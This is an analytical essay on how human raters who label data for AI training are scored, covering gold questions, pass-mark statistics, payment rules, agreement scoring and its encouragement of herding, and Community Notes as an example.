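*I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened after raters began to see their scores. Fowler is a television writer who took 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. On one project, raters captioned and time-stamped videos, and reviewers graded the work from 1 to 5. The reviewers kept the grades to themselves at first, but a few weeks in, managers revealed them to encourage competition. Most people seemed to score around 2, and managers threatened to remove those who consistently scored lower. They also announced a "golden batch" of tasks for people who consistently scored 5 while working well below the recommended time.

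Fowler reports that grades went down no matter how hard people worked. Reviewers' corrections included changing "t-shirt" to "a t-shirt" and "red" to "maroon". A rater who wants a better grade from such a reviewer has to learn the reviewer's preferred wording, which makes the captions more accurate only if that wording describes the scene better. This wasn't a clean test of showing people their scores, because the standards seemed to keep changing and Fowler had only a partial view of other people's grades.

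One colleague, whom Fowler calls Linda, took the grades well. She wrote on Slack that she studied each task graded 1 to understand the problem and each task graded 5 to see what she had done right. A platform would like raters to use scores this way, and this is the closest any of these accounts comes to a rater saying that scoring improved their work. Fowler doesn't report whether Linda's grades rose. If they did, she might have been writing better captions or might just have learned what the reviewers liked.

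Managers sometimes tell raters what to write. On Fowler's first project, which paid $52 an hour, raters graded a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and justified each grade in writing. Managers asked them to copy the wording of their justifications from the scoring guidelines, because original language might throw the model off. Anyone who later examined those labels would find near-identical justifications from different raters and might suspect them of copying from one another or from a chatbot, even though they were following instructions.

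*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. Citing earlier studies, it describes how the threat of non-payment leads workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural judgement and guess "what the requester wants". The paper calls this performative alignment.

This worker is trying to match the client instead of other raters, but reasons the same way. If many raters find a phrase insulting but mark it as harmless because they expect a foreign client to see it that way, their labels will agree closely and the client will never learn that it offends. Munir and colleagues make a plausible case that this happens, but don't estimate how many workers do it or on what share of items.

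### Losing work without knowing why

Raters can adapt only to the score they think they have, and a sudden loss of work may be their only clue to it. People at DataAnnotation, owned by the data company Surge AI, talk of "the dash of death" when they log in and find no tasks on their dashboard. Dzieza spoke to a Texan who had been teaching voice models to respond with appropriate feeling. One morning the man found no tasks, and the support button no longer worked. He wondered whether he had worked too much or his quality had slipped, and expected never to find out. Uber, which also hires people to train Google's AI, dismissed one contractor by email about a week after they started, without giving a reason. Others received no hours at all, according to a Business Insider report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

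Annotators often lose work or pay for reasons unrelated to their scores. Dzieza explains that a laboratory will buy a batch of data, pause the project to see how the data affects its model, then change its requirements or cancel. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people had been tagging videos for $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same job for $16 an hour, and the lower rate applied regardless of their scores. Mercor told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time.

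Raters who can't tell whether they lost work because of a bad score or a cancelled project may draw the wrong conclusion. For example, a rater who began marking more answers as ties shortly before the client paused the project might blame the ties for the lost work and avoid them from then on. The rater's labels would then change even though no one had penalized the ties.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

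These accounts draw on very small samples of the workforces they describe. Bansal interviewed ten people when GlobalLogic had about 1,500 raters working on Google's AI products. Dzieza interviewed roughly 30 people across the industry, while Mercor alone has around 30,000 people working each week.

The samples were not random either. AWU-CWA and TechEquity piloted their survey with union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to see it and to answer. Dzieza also met a playwright making $10,000 a month, and raters who earn that much have less reason to fill in a union's survey.

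Other raters keep quiet because talking is risky. Confidentiality agreements forbid many of them to discuss their work, and most of those who spoke to Dzieza asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Levario, a task lead at GlobalLogic, told Fortune (2025) that managers had deleted posts about working conditions and held a meeting to discourage more.

Unhappy raters are probably over-represented in interviews and surveys, which would exaggerate complaints about time limits and unfair grades. But the same interviews and surveys may well understate how many raters copy from chatbots or click at random, because raters could lose their jobs by admitting it.

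Motives are also hard to untangle, even when a rater is frank. The retail expert who turned to chatbots faced a hard task, a shrinking time limit, a tracker and the threat of removal at the same time. A longer time limit, better pay or a gentler removal rule might have been enough to stop her. To separate these causes, a study would have to change one and hold the others constant.

Bansal, Cox, Dzieza and Fowler quote no rater who describes herding to protect an agreement score. Perhaps few raters do it, or they do it without quite noticing. It may also seem too minor to tell a reporter about when they are working unpaid hours and losing jobs overnight.

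## Scoring raters on questions with known answers

Of the ways to score raters, gold questions, whose answers are already known, give an honest rater the least reason to misreport, but only as long as the answer key is right and raters can't tell gold questions from ordinary work. A platform that drops raters because of their scores also needs to ask enough gold questions that the scores depend more on skill than on luck.

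### Choosing and placing the questions

A gold question should be one that careful raters usually get right and careless raters often miss. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of how researchers pay people to label images, notes that workers easily spot questions that are too easy, while very hard ones are a poor guide to whether somebody tried. In a preference comparison, for example, one answer could be fluent but get a date wrong, and the other plain but correct. A rater who checks dates will choose the correct answer, while one who skims will often choose the fluent one. A pair in which one answer is gibberish would catch only people who click without looking.

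Answer keys also contain mistakes. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on writing image captions in a chosen style, revised or removed a few gold questions that workers consistently missed. Some workers successfully challenged the official answer. Raters can object only to a mark they can see, so when gold questions are hidden, the requester has to look for errors in the key. If raters who do well elsewhere keep missing the same question, it shouldn't count toward their scores until someone has rechecked the answer.

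Gold questions should have the same layout and mix of topics as the rest of the work, and appear at random positions. CrowdFlower, the platform that *SemStyle* used, never gave a worker the same gold question twice, so the size of the gold set limited how many tasks each person could do. *SemStyle* enlarged the set by adding ordinary questions on which all three raters had agreed. This takes little extra work, but it favours easy questions and can record a shared mistake as the correct answer.

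Projects differ widely in how many gold questions they use. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which labelled comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, mixed them in at a rate of 2 percent. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least 20 percent of each rater's judgements were on gold questions.

### Luck and the pass mark

Suppose a platform drops any rater who gets fewer than 16 of 20 gold questions right. If a rater's true accuracy is p and the answers are independent, the chance of getting exactly k right is

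C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. Adding the chances for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 gives the chance of passing. A rater who is right 85 percent of the time passes about 83 percent of the time. One who is right 75 percent of the time passes about 41 percent of the time. Longer tests with the same 80 percent pass mark separate the two better.

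| Gold questions | Pass mark | Chance of passing if right 85% of the time | Chance of passing if right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 83% | 41% |
| 50 | 40 | 88% | 26% |
| 100 | 80 | 93% | 15% |

Honest raters can lose work by chance when a test is short. If 80 of 100 raters are right 85 percent of the time and the other 20 are right 75 percent of the time, the 20-question test fails about 14 of the better raters and 12 of the weaker ones, so more than half of the people who lose work were good enough to keep. Repeating the test makes this worse, because a rater with 85 percent accuracy has only a 47 percent chance of passing four in a row. A single wrong answer in the key lowers that rater's chance of passing one test from 83 to 71 percent.

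These raters can't tell from the result that they were unlucky. Like the people who lost work when a client cancelled a project, they may look for a cause in their own answers and change something that was fine.

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to set pass marks. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to batches of labels. The requester chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how much risk to tolerate of rejecting good work and of accepting bad work. These choices determine the sample size and the number of errors to allow. Klie and colleagues find that acceptance sampling can cut the number of inspections by up to half compared with estimating the error rate, with the same guarantees.

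The same calculation applies to an individual rater. If a platform accepts a 15 percent error rate but not 25 percent, and tolerates a 5 percent risk of failing a good rater and a 10 percent risk of keeping a bad one, it needs roughly 135 gold questions to test each rater. If 2 percent of items are gold questions, a rater would answer that many after nearly 7,000 items.

A second chance protects honest raters with less testing. If those who fail can take another 20 fresh questions, 97 percent of raters with 85 percent accuracy pass within two attempts, but so do 66 percent of those with 75 percent accuracy. Klie and colleagues describe a stricter version, double sampling, which decides clear cases on a small first sample, takes a second sample only for borderline ones, and counts the errors from both together. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, raters who fell below the threshold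 paused, retrained on the ambiguous cases and qualified again before continuing. DataAnnotation doesn't let anyone retake its entry test, so raters who fail it through bad luck stay excluded.

Raters who fail may also go unpaid for the work they have done. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) objects to screening questions at the start of a task for this reason. It favours an initial task that almost anyone can do, after which only those who did well continue, so that the requester bears the cost of finding good raters.

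A well-known rule of thumb is that each worker's number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of items they answer, or 32 for 1,000 items. It comes from Liu, Steyvers and Ihler's *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, which studied how to get the most accurate combined estimate of numerical values, such as prices, from a fixed amount of work. Even fewer gold questions were needed when the method also learned from workers' other answers. Deciding to drop a worker requires more evidence than the rule provides, because a mistake costs them their income, whereas giving their estimates a slightly wrong weight does little harm.

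### When raters recognise the test

A longer test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help much if raters know which questions are gold. Consider a rater who is right on 60 percent of ordinary items, recognises half of the gold questions and takes enough care to get all of those right. Their expected score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

This rater passes the 20-question test about 63 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if they recognised none of the gold questions. They are more likely to pass than an honest rater with 75 percent accuracy. With 100 gold questions and a pass mark of 80, they would pass 56 percent of the time, while an honest rater with the same true accuracy would almost never pass.

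Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that raters who pool information can recognize gold questions from small, reused sets. A requester is therefore better off continually replacing gold questions than running a longer test with old ones.

### How a pass-or-fail bonus affects effort

Raters who can't recognise the gold questions may still adjust their effort to the pass mark. In the principal–agent model of Liu and colleagues, the company announces a base wage and a bonus for passing. The rater then decides how much effort to make, weighing the expected pay against the work. The company estimates that effort from the answers to n gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate clears the mark. The company's payoff is the value of the data minus the wage.

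In ordinary statistical testing, the thing being tested doesn't react to the test. If a rater's effort stayed safely above the pass mark, the risk of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the number of questions grew. Four times as many questions would cut a 10 percent risk to about 0.01 percent.

When the rater in the model is well above the pass mark, they reduce their effort and let their accuracy fall towards it. A more precise test lets them safely stay closer to the mark, but because their safety margin shrinks almost as fast as the test becomes more precise, luck still affects the result.

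Liu and colleagues prove that if the company sets the pass mark and the bonus so that raters choose the effort it wants, the risk of failing a rater who makes that effort can fall in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. They also prove that no pass-or-fail test can guarantee a faster rate. At this rate, going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts a 10 percent risk only to about 4.4 percent. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at the same rate.

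Paying in proportion to the gold score does better on this measure, with a loss that falls in proportion to 1/n. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can improve on that rate in its version of the model. But Liu and colleagues point out that proportional pay gives the company less control over how much effort the rater chooses to make.

The model assumes that raters know the rule, dislike risk and adjust their effort precisely. Real raters often don't know the pass mark, so it is hard for them to do just enough to clear it. The slow rate is best read as a warning about what could happen once raters have had months to learn a fixed pass mark.

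Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from their theory. The answers should be highly certain, because if people split evenly on a comparison, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. The gold questions should also have a similar format to the other questions, or raters will save their effort for the gold ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred.

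To find questions with known answers, researchers have used a reward model that has already learned from human preferences. If the model gives answer A a probability P of being preferred, its certainty is 2 × |P − ½|, and the researchers keep the comparisons with the highest certainty. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model matched the existing label more than 90 percent of the time among the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. They suggest that human experts then filter the candidates.

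That last step matters because a reward model that has learned to score long answers higher will assign very high confidence to some pairs for the wrong reason. Without that step, raters who correctly reject the padded answers would lose marks. The pairs with the highest confidence are also likely to be easy, so a rater's gold score will probably overstate their accuracy on closer pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the criteria with 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. They were paid £1, plus a 50p bonus if they got both gold questions right. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like the others. The other half saw the same two questions with an instruction that named the response to select.

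| Type of gold question | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who passed | Accuracy on ordinary items, raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the other questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic gold separated better raters from worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is thin. Each rater answered only seven ordinary questions, so the 4-point advantage is less than a third of a question per person. The result also doesn't show that realistic gold made anyone work harder, because it compares people who passed with people who failed, and the careful ones may have been careful anyway.

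### Showing raters their mistakes

Hidden gold lets a platform assess raters but doesn't teach them anything. Visible gold shows raters the correct answer right after they respond. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested visible gold at Amazon against several standard ways of improving quality. Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. The researchers measured accuracy as the area where a worker's box overlapped the correct box, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored zero.

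| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task, no visible gold | 73.7 |
| Visible gold on one image in five | 75.5 |
| Splitting images into small tasks, with workers marking the faces first | 71.7 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Splitting images into small tasks, with faces marked from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Low base pay plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 |
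| Workers taking turns to add to the same image | 55.6 |

Only visible gold did better than the ordinary task. Having workers mark the faces first was not significantly different from the ordinary task, and the other four methods were significantly worse. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that the low base pay discouraged people because they had to trust a requester to pay the rest later.

They then varied when the visible gold questions appeared. Workers scored 75.5 whether the gold all came at the start or was spread evenly, but quality held steady only with the even spread. When all the gold came first, quality declined as people worked through more images. A mixed schedule, which began with many gold questions and thinned them to one in twenty, scored 75.7 and used about half as much gold over 100 tasks. Whether workers faced a warning or could earn a bonus made no significant difference.

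The best version reached 79.3. It showed a running accuracy score and quality tier above the task, paid bonuses by tier, and immediately gave anyone who failed a gold question another one. It also blocked workers who had a low average and failed three gold questions in a row, so some of the gain may come from removing weak workers rather than teaching them. Many workers also left after a few tasks in the visible-gold conditions, apparently put off by the checks. Only 24 workers produced the baseline, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have moved its average by a point or two.

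Visible gold helps honest raters because they can see when an answer key is wrong and report it. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend giving them a way to do so. However, a question is no longer secret once a rater has seen the answer, so the platform needs a steady supply of new questions.

In preference comparisons, the effect of feedback depends on what it tells the rater. Telling raters that they missed a wrong date is likely to make them check dates. Telling them only that the requester preferred the other answer teaches them to predict the requester. *MultiProSE* (2025), which labelled Arabic texts for sentiment and emotion, told raters about each gold question they got wrong. On an emotionally ambiguous text, such a correction could make raters read more carefully, or it could teach them to predict the requester's label.

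### Letting raters skip

A rater who doesn't know the answer usually has to guess, and the guess counts as much in the data as a considered judgement. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip instead. In their example, the reward starts at 10 cents and three gold questions are hidden in the task. Each gold question answered correctly doubles the reward, so three correct answers earn 80 cents. Skipping a gold question leaves the reward unchanged, and answering any of them wrong reduces it to zero.

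A rater who is 70 percent sure of an answer multiplies their expected reward by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 by giving it. At 40 percent, the multiplier is 0.8, so skipping is better. The break-even point, which Shah and Zhou call the threshold T, is 50 percent here. In general, a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T.

A two-way preference comparison needs a higher threshold, because a rater is always at least 50 percent confident in the option they think is better. With T at 75 percent and the same 80-cent maximum, the reward starts at 33.75 cents and rises by a third with each correct answer. On average, a rater earns more by answering when 90 percent sure and by skipping when 60 percent sure.

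A rule that adds up rewards can also produce honest skipping, for instance by paying a fixed sum for each correct answer and T times that sum for each skip. But it would still pay someone who answers two-way questions by flipping a coin half the maximum on average, or 40 cents in this example. With three gold questions, the multiplicative rule pays the same person an average of 10 cents, and each additional gold question halves that.

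Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that makes honest skipping the best choice and also pays the minimum when every attempted gold answer is wrong. The proof starts from the fact that a rater whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping:

T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Suppose the minimum pay is zero, and a rater has answered one gold question wrongly and skipped the rest. Their pay is zero. If they had answered one of the skipped questions, the left-hand side would also have to equal zero. Since pay can't be negative, they must then get nothing whether that answer is right or wrong. Repeating the argument shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the pay to zero. Since "pay if wrong" is zero, a right answer must pay exactly 1/T times as much as a skip.

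Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine Mechanical Turk tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers did a standard version, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could also state their confidence. Under the new rules, workers got a much smaller share of the questions they attempted wrong, at a similar or lower cost. Majority votes in the five multiple-choice tasks were also usually more accurate, often with half as many errors or fewer, even though some workers had skipped questions.

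The standard version had neither a skip button nor the new payment rule, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and don't expect people to master a payment rule in a few minutes. A skip button alone may bring much of the benefit. If so, adding one would be an easy improvement, and would reverse Google's decision to stop letting raters skip prompts on unfamiliar subjects.

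The full rule suits small bonuses better than access to work. Someone who answers gold questions with 90 percent accuracy has only a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 right, and a single wrong answer loses everything. Shah and Zhou reason that workers do many small tasks, so good and bad luck average out over a day, but this doesn't apply to losing a project that pays for months of rent.

### When the known answer is an opinion

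Shah and Zhou assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. Many preference comparisons don't, so the "known" answer is the requester's opinion. A rater who expects the requester to disagree with them then has a reason to report the requester's view instead of their own, which is the same problem that agreement scores create.

Whether that is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may be a representative group with some authority of their own to decide how a model should behave.

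Testing raters against the designers' labels works when the goal is to apply the designers' judgement to more items. If a company wants chatbot answers that follow its own policy, a rater who applies a different policy is making mistakes, even if the rater is sincere. The test also works for facts that anyone can check, such as a date. But if the company wants to know what the public prefers, the test removes raters who disagree with the designers, even though their preferences are part of what the company wants to measure.

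Early RLHF projects tended to use raters to extend the designers' judgement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly by how often they ranked answers as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75 percent. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2020 project in which researchers agreed with each other on only about 60 percent of four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25 percent. At that rate of agreement, a researcher taking the 16-out-of-20 test with a colleague's answer key would pass about one time in twenty.

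The survey also describes a project that reached 77 percent agreement between researchers and raters by giving the raters detailed instructions, regular feedback and an ongoing way to ask questions. Agreement would rise whether the raters had become better judges or had just learned the researchers' preferences.

Questions that closely divide people also make the score nearly useless for detecting effort. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A, and a rater and an expert each judge carefully and independently. They will match 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a rater who flips a coin will match the expert 50 percent of the time. It would take several thousand comparisons to tell the two raters apart reliably. If 90 percent of people prefer A, the careful rater will match 82 percent of the time, and a short test can distinguish the two.

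*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert who knew exactly how the population would split would need to check 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to assess their effort reasonably well. On the fourth, where most comparisons had a clear winner, far fewer were enough. A company that can afford to have experts check hundreds of labels per rater every week could have those experts do the labelling instead.

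The paper proposes showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether they make the same choice both times. The score doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion, so a careful rater with unusual preferences can do well. But raters can be consistent without being careful. A rater who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score, and so would one who remembers and repeats their earlier choices.

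Coyne's main recommendation is to split the judgement into parts. Raters could mark separately whether an answer contains a factual error, whether it follows the company's policy and which answer they would rather receive. The requester can use gold questions to score the first two. For the third, the requester could use them only to catch raters who aren't reading, with pairs in which one answer is so much better that no sincere preference would explain choosing the other.

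Somebody has to decide which answers to a gold question no rater could sincerely give. A dataset curator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described quality filters that removed African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular because it wasn't "perfect English". If the wrong answer to a gold question is written in such a dialect, raters who choose it could be removed in the same way. For *CEI* (2026), a dataset about what speakers really mean, an expert reviewed items on which all three raters disagreed and judged whether the item was ambiguous or somebody had made a mistake. The same review would suit any gold question that one group of raters misses much more often than another.

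## Scoring raters by agreement with each other

A company that doesn't want to grade raters against its own opinion can score them by how often they agree with each other. This works well on items where nearly all careful readers give the same answer. On items where careful readers disagree, a rater who guesses what the others will say scores higher than one who answers honestly.

### How honest raters fall below the cutoff

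Suppose that on every item 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and 20 percent prefer the other, and that the platform compares each rater with a randomly chosen peer. A typical honest rater is in the majority on 80 percent of items, so their expected agreement is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

Suppose each item has two possible answers, 80 percent of raters choose the more common one, and raters are scored on how often they match another rater picked at random. An honest rater with less common tastes, who is in the minority on 30 percent of items, matches 62 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A rater who always correctly predicts the majority answer and marks it matches 80 percent of the time. If the platform keeps only raters who reach 70 percent, then of these two it will in the long run keep only the one who follows the majority.

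| Rater | Expected agreement | Chance of reaching 70% over 100 comparisons | Over 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Honest, in the minority on 30% of items | 62% | 6% | Almost none |
| Honest, in the minority on 20% of items | 68% | 38% | 9% |
| Always marks the expected majority answer | 80% | 99% | Almost certain |

With gold questions, a longer test makes good raters less likely to fail by chance. But when raters are scored by agreement with each other, an honest rater whose true agreement rate is below the cutoff is more likely to fail a longer test.

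Comparing each rater with the majority of five peers raises the three rates to 68, 77 and 94 percent. A typical honest rater therefore now passes, but the advantage of herding over typical honest answering grows from 12 percentage points to nearly 18.

Herding also makes the data look better. Suppose raters are split 80–20 on a question. If half of them start marking the answer they expect most others to give, the recorded split becomes 90–10, and average agreement between raters rises from 68 to 82 percent. A manager who tracks agreement would see a large improvement, although nobody's judgement has changed.

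### Reporting what everyone knows

In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) studied the general case, which they call output agreement, in which two people answer the same question and their pay depends only on how close their answers are. They show that these rules can elicit common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that the others know, and so on. Reporting the answer that common knowledge supports is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone. A rater's private knowledge may not help them match the other rater, even if it is correct.

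Their worked example shows how badly scoring raters by agreement can go. Put in terms of preference comparisons, an expert and a generalist judge which of two answers has the right date. The expert always knows, but the generalist notices only obvious mistakes.

| Situation | How often | The expert's judgement | The generalist's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 40% | A | Probably A |
| B is right, and the mistake in A is subtle | 35% | B | Probably A |
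| B is right, and the mistake in A is obvious | 25% | B | B |

When the generalist sees no mistake, A is right 53 percent of the time (40 out of 75), so an honest generalist marks A. The platform pays both raters only if they match, and each thinks about what the other will do.

1. The expert sees that B is right but can't tell whether the generalist will notice the mistake. In 35 of those 60 cases the generalist will mark A, so the expert marks A too.
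2. The expert now marks A in every situation.
3. The generalist realises this and marks A even when the mistake is obvious.

Both raters end up always marking A, even though B is right 60 percent of the time. In a quarter of cases, both raters know that B is right and mark A anyway.

Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people really reason this way, and few raters would follow the chain to its end. But the first step alone does damage, because it keeps the expert from reporting what they know. The result also depends on the type of question. If two people estimate a number and lose money in proportion to the squared gap between their estimates, the same reasoning leads them to the average that common knowledge supports. When they have to pick the most likely option, as in a preference comparison, it doesn't always lead them to the option that common knowledge supports.

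Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly the best choice for every group of raters unless the designer knows how the raters' information is related or assumes something about it. Their proof uses one expert who can tell two situations apart, among raters who can't. The others answer the same way in both situations, so the same answer pays the expert best in both, even if the truth is different. Payment rules that correct for chance agreement rely on assumptions about how raters' information is related.

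Output agreement also has uninformative equilibria, in which the ratings reveal nothing about the items. If everyone always marks A, each rater gets full credit and would lose credit by reading the items and sometimes marking B. Waggoner and Chen suggest verifying a small share of ratings, or occasionally comparing a rater with a trusted person who rates properly. They also point out that common knowledge depends on the group. A wrong drug dose that a general pool would miss may be obvious to every pharmacist, so comparing pharmacists only with one another lets them report it without losing credit.

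### The ESP game

The ESP game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, scored players by output agreement. It paired strangers at random, showed both the same image and asked them to type words for it. The first word they both typed became a label for the image and earned them points. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 images. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had produced more than 50 million labels by July 2008.

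The game's labels were probably correct. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* explains that two people who can't communicate are unlikely to type the same word unless it describes the image. But the labels were often generic. Jain and Parkes cite an analysis in which 81 percent of images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man". To push players towards new words, the game listed some existing labels as off-limits. Across about 14,500 images, more than 10 percent of these off-limits words were colours.

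In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic wrote a program that played without looking at the image, predicting the next label from the labels already there. It matched its human partner on 69 percent of all images, and on 81 percent of those with at least one off-limits word. A high agreement score therefore did not prove that a player had looked at the image.

Jain and Parkes offer an explanation using a model in which a player can make little effort and think only of common words, or make more effort and draw on the full range. If players just want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type the most common words first. This is also a player's best strategy when their partner works hard but types common words first.

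If players value matching on rare words sufficiently more than matching on common ones, they do worse by typing the common words first, and under some further conditions high effort is an equilibrium. Google gave more points for descriptive labels in its own version of the game, but Weber and colleagues found that the labels still included many colours, synonyms and generic words.

Players who typed "man" instead of "firefighter" were still giving a true label, so the game is better evidence that agreement scoring encourages low effort than that it makes people report against their own judgement. A preference comparison has no vague but true option. The nearest equivalent is choosing by a feature everyone can see at a glance, such as length.

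### How shared errors earn extra weight

Dawid–Skene estimation does not avoid the problem. It weights raters by estimated accuracy instead of counting their votes equally, but it infers that accuracy from agreement. In the earlier example of three raters and six comparisons, rater 3 had an estimated accuracy of 50 percent. We can extend the example with a fourth rater who gives the same answers as rater 3 because both pick the longer response.

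1. Items 3 and 4 are now ties, with raters 1 and 2 on one side and raters 3 and 4 on the other. Giving half credit for ties, raters 3 and 4 match the majority on five items of six, and raters 1 and 2 on four.
2. These records give raters 3 and 4 odds of 5 to 1 each, and raters 1 and 2 odds of 2 to 1.
3. On item 3, the longer response now has combined odds of 5 × 5 = 25 against 2 × 2 = 4, or a probability of 86 percent.
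4. The method takes this as further evidence that raters 3 and 4 are accurate, gives them more weight, and repeats until the numbers settle.

| | With three raters | After adding rater 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | 79% | 50% |
| Estimated accuracy of rater 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of rater 4 | – | 100% |
| Item 3 | A (93%) | B (100%) |
| Item 4 | B (93%) | A (100%) |
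| Items 5 and 6 | Ties | Both follow raters 3 and 4 |

The two careful raters now appear to be guessing, and every final label favors the longer response. The method counts the same shortcut twice because it treats the fourth set of answers as independent evidence.

This case is extreme because it has only six items and four raters. A large pool of independent raters would outweigh one such pair, but an agreement score gives everyone in the pool the same reason to herd. Suppose honest raters match the estimated labels 80 percent of the time and a herding rater matches them 95 percent of the time. The herding rater gets odds of 19 to 1, while two honest raters together get 16 to 1 (4 × 4), so one person who predicts the majority can outvote two people who read the answers and disagreed.

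The effect can also outlast the batch. If the platform turns these labels into gold questions, honest raters will lose marks for contradicting them.

### Community Notes

Agreement among raters affects people's standing in X's Community Notes, a large working system with public data. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful.

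An algorithm decides which notes meet that test. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models each one as

average rating + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear. The system therefore scores raters against a consensus across viewpoints, which should reduce the reward for siding with the larger camp.

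In September 2022 the company, then called Twitter, tied the right to write notes to a score called Rating Impact. Twitter announced that new contributors start at zero and must reach five before they can write notes. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note later receives, and falls when the rating is the opposite of that status.

A separate score determines how much a contributor's ratings count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, as it stood in September 2025, gives the formula

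(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of ratings eligible for scoring, s is how many of them matched the final status, and h is how many notes the person rated helpful that others overwhelmingly marked as abusive. Anyone below 0.66 drops out of the second round of scoring, which helps decide a note's status. Someone with 30 eligible ratings therefore needs 20 matches, and a single abusive note rated helpful would cancel 10 of them.

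Only ratings made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before it first receives a status count toward a rater's score, so raters gain nothing by waiting to see the result or by rating old notes. They can still try to predict the result. Most notes never get enough ratings for a final verdict, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, so the rule also gives raters a reason to choose notes whose outcome looks certain.

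In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in behaviour after the 2022 rule. They ran the platform's published algorithm on its public data to estimate each rater's viewpoint, and compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the majority side | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
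| Correlation between ratings and how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's (1,202 established raters) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Average squared error when predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Minority raters also seemed to avoid controversial notes. Over the 12 weeks on either side of the change, the share of their ratings that went to these notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. A rater who wants to match the final status has good reason to do this, since consensus is easier to predict on a note about a doctored photo than on one about immigration. Paid raters who can skip items or choose projects can do the same, and a buyer who checks only the submitted labels wouldn't notice.

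This is the closest available evidence that an agreement rule in a working system changes what people report. But the new rule took effect for all raters at about the same time as several other changes. Twitter was admitting more contributors and showing notes to more people, the algorithm's definition of a helpful note became looser, and the company changed owners in late October. Any of these could have changed who rated which notes and how they rated them.

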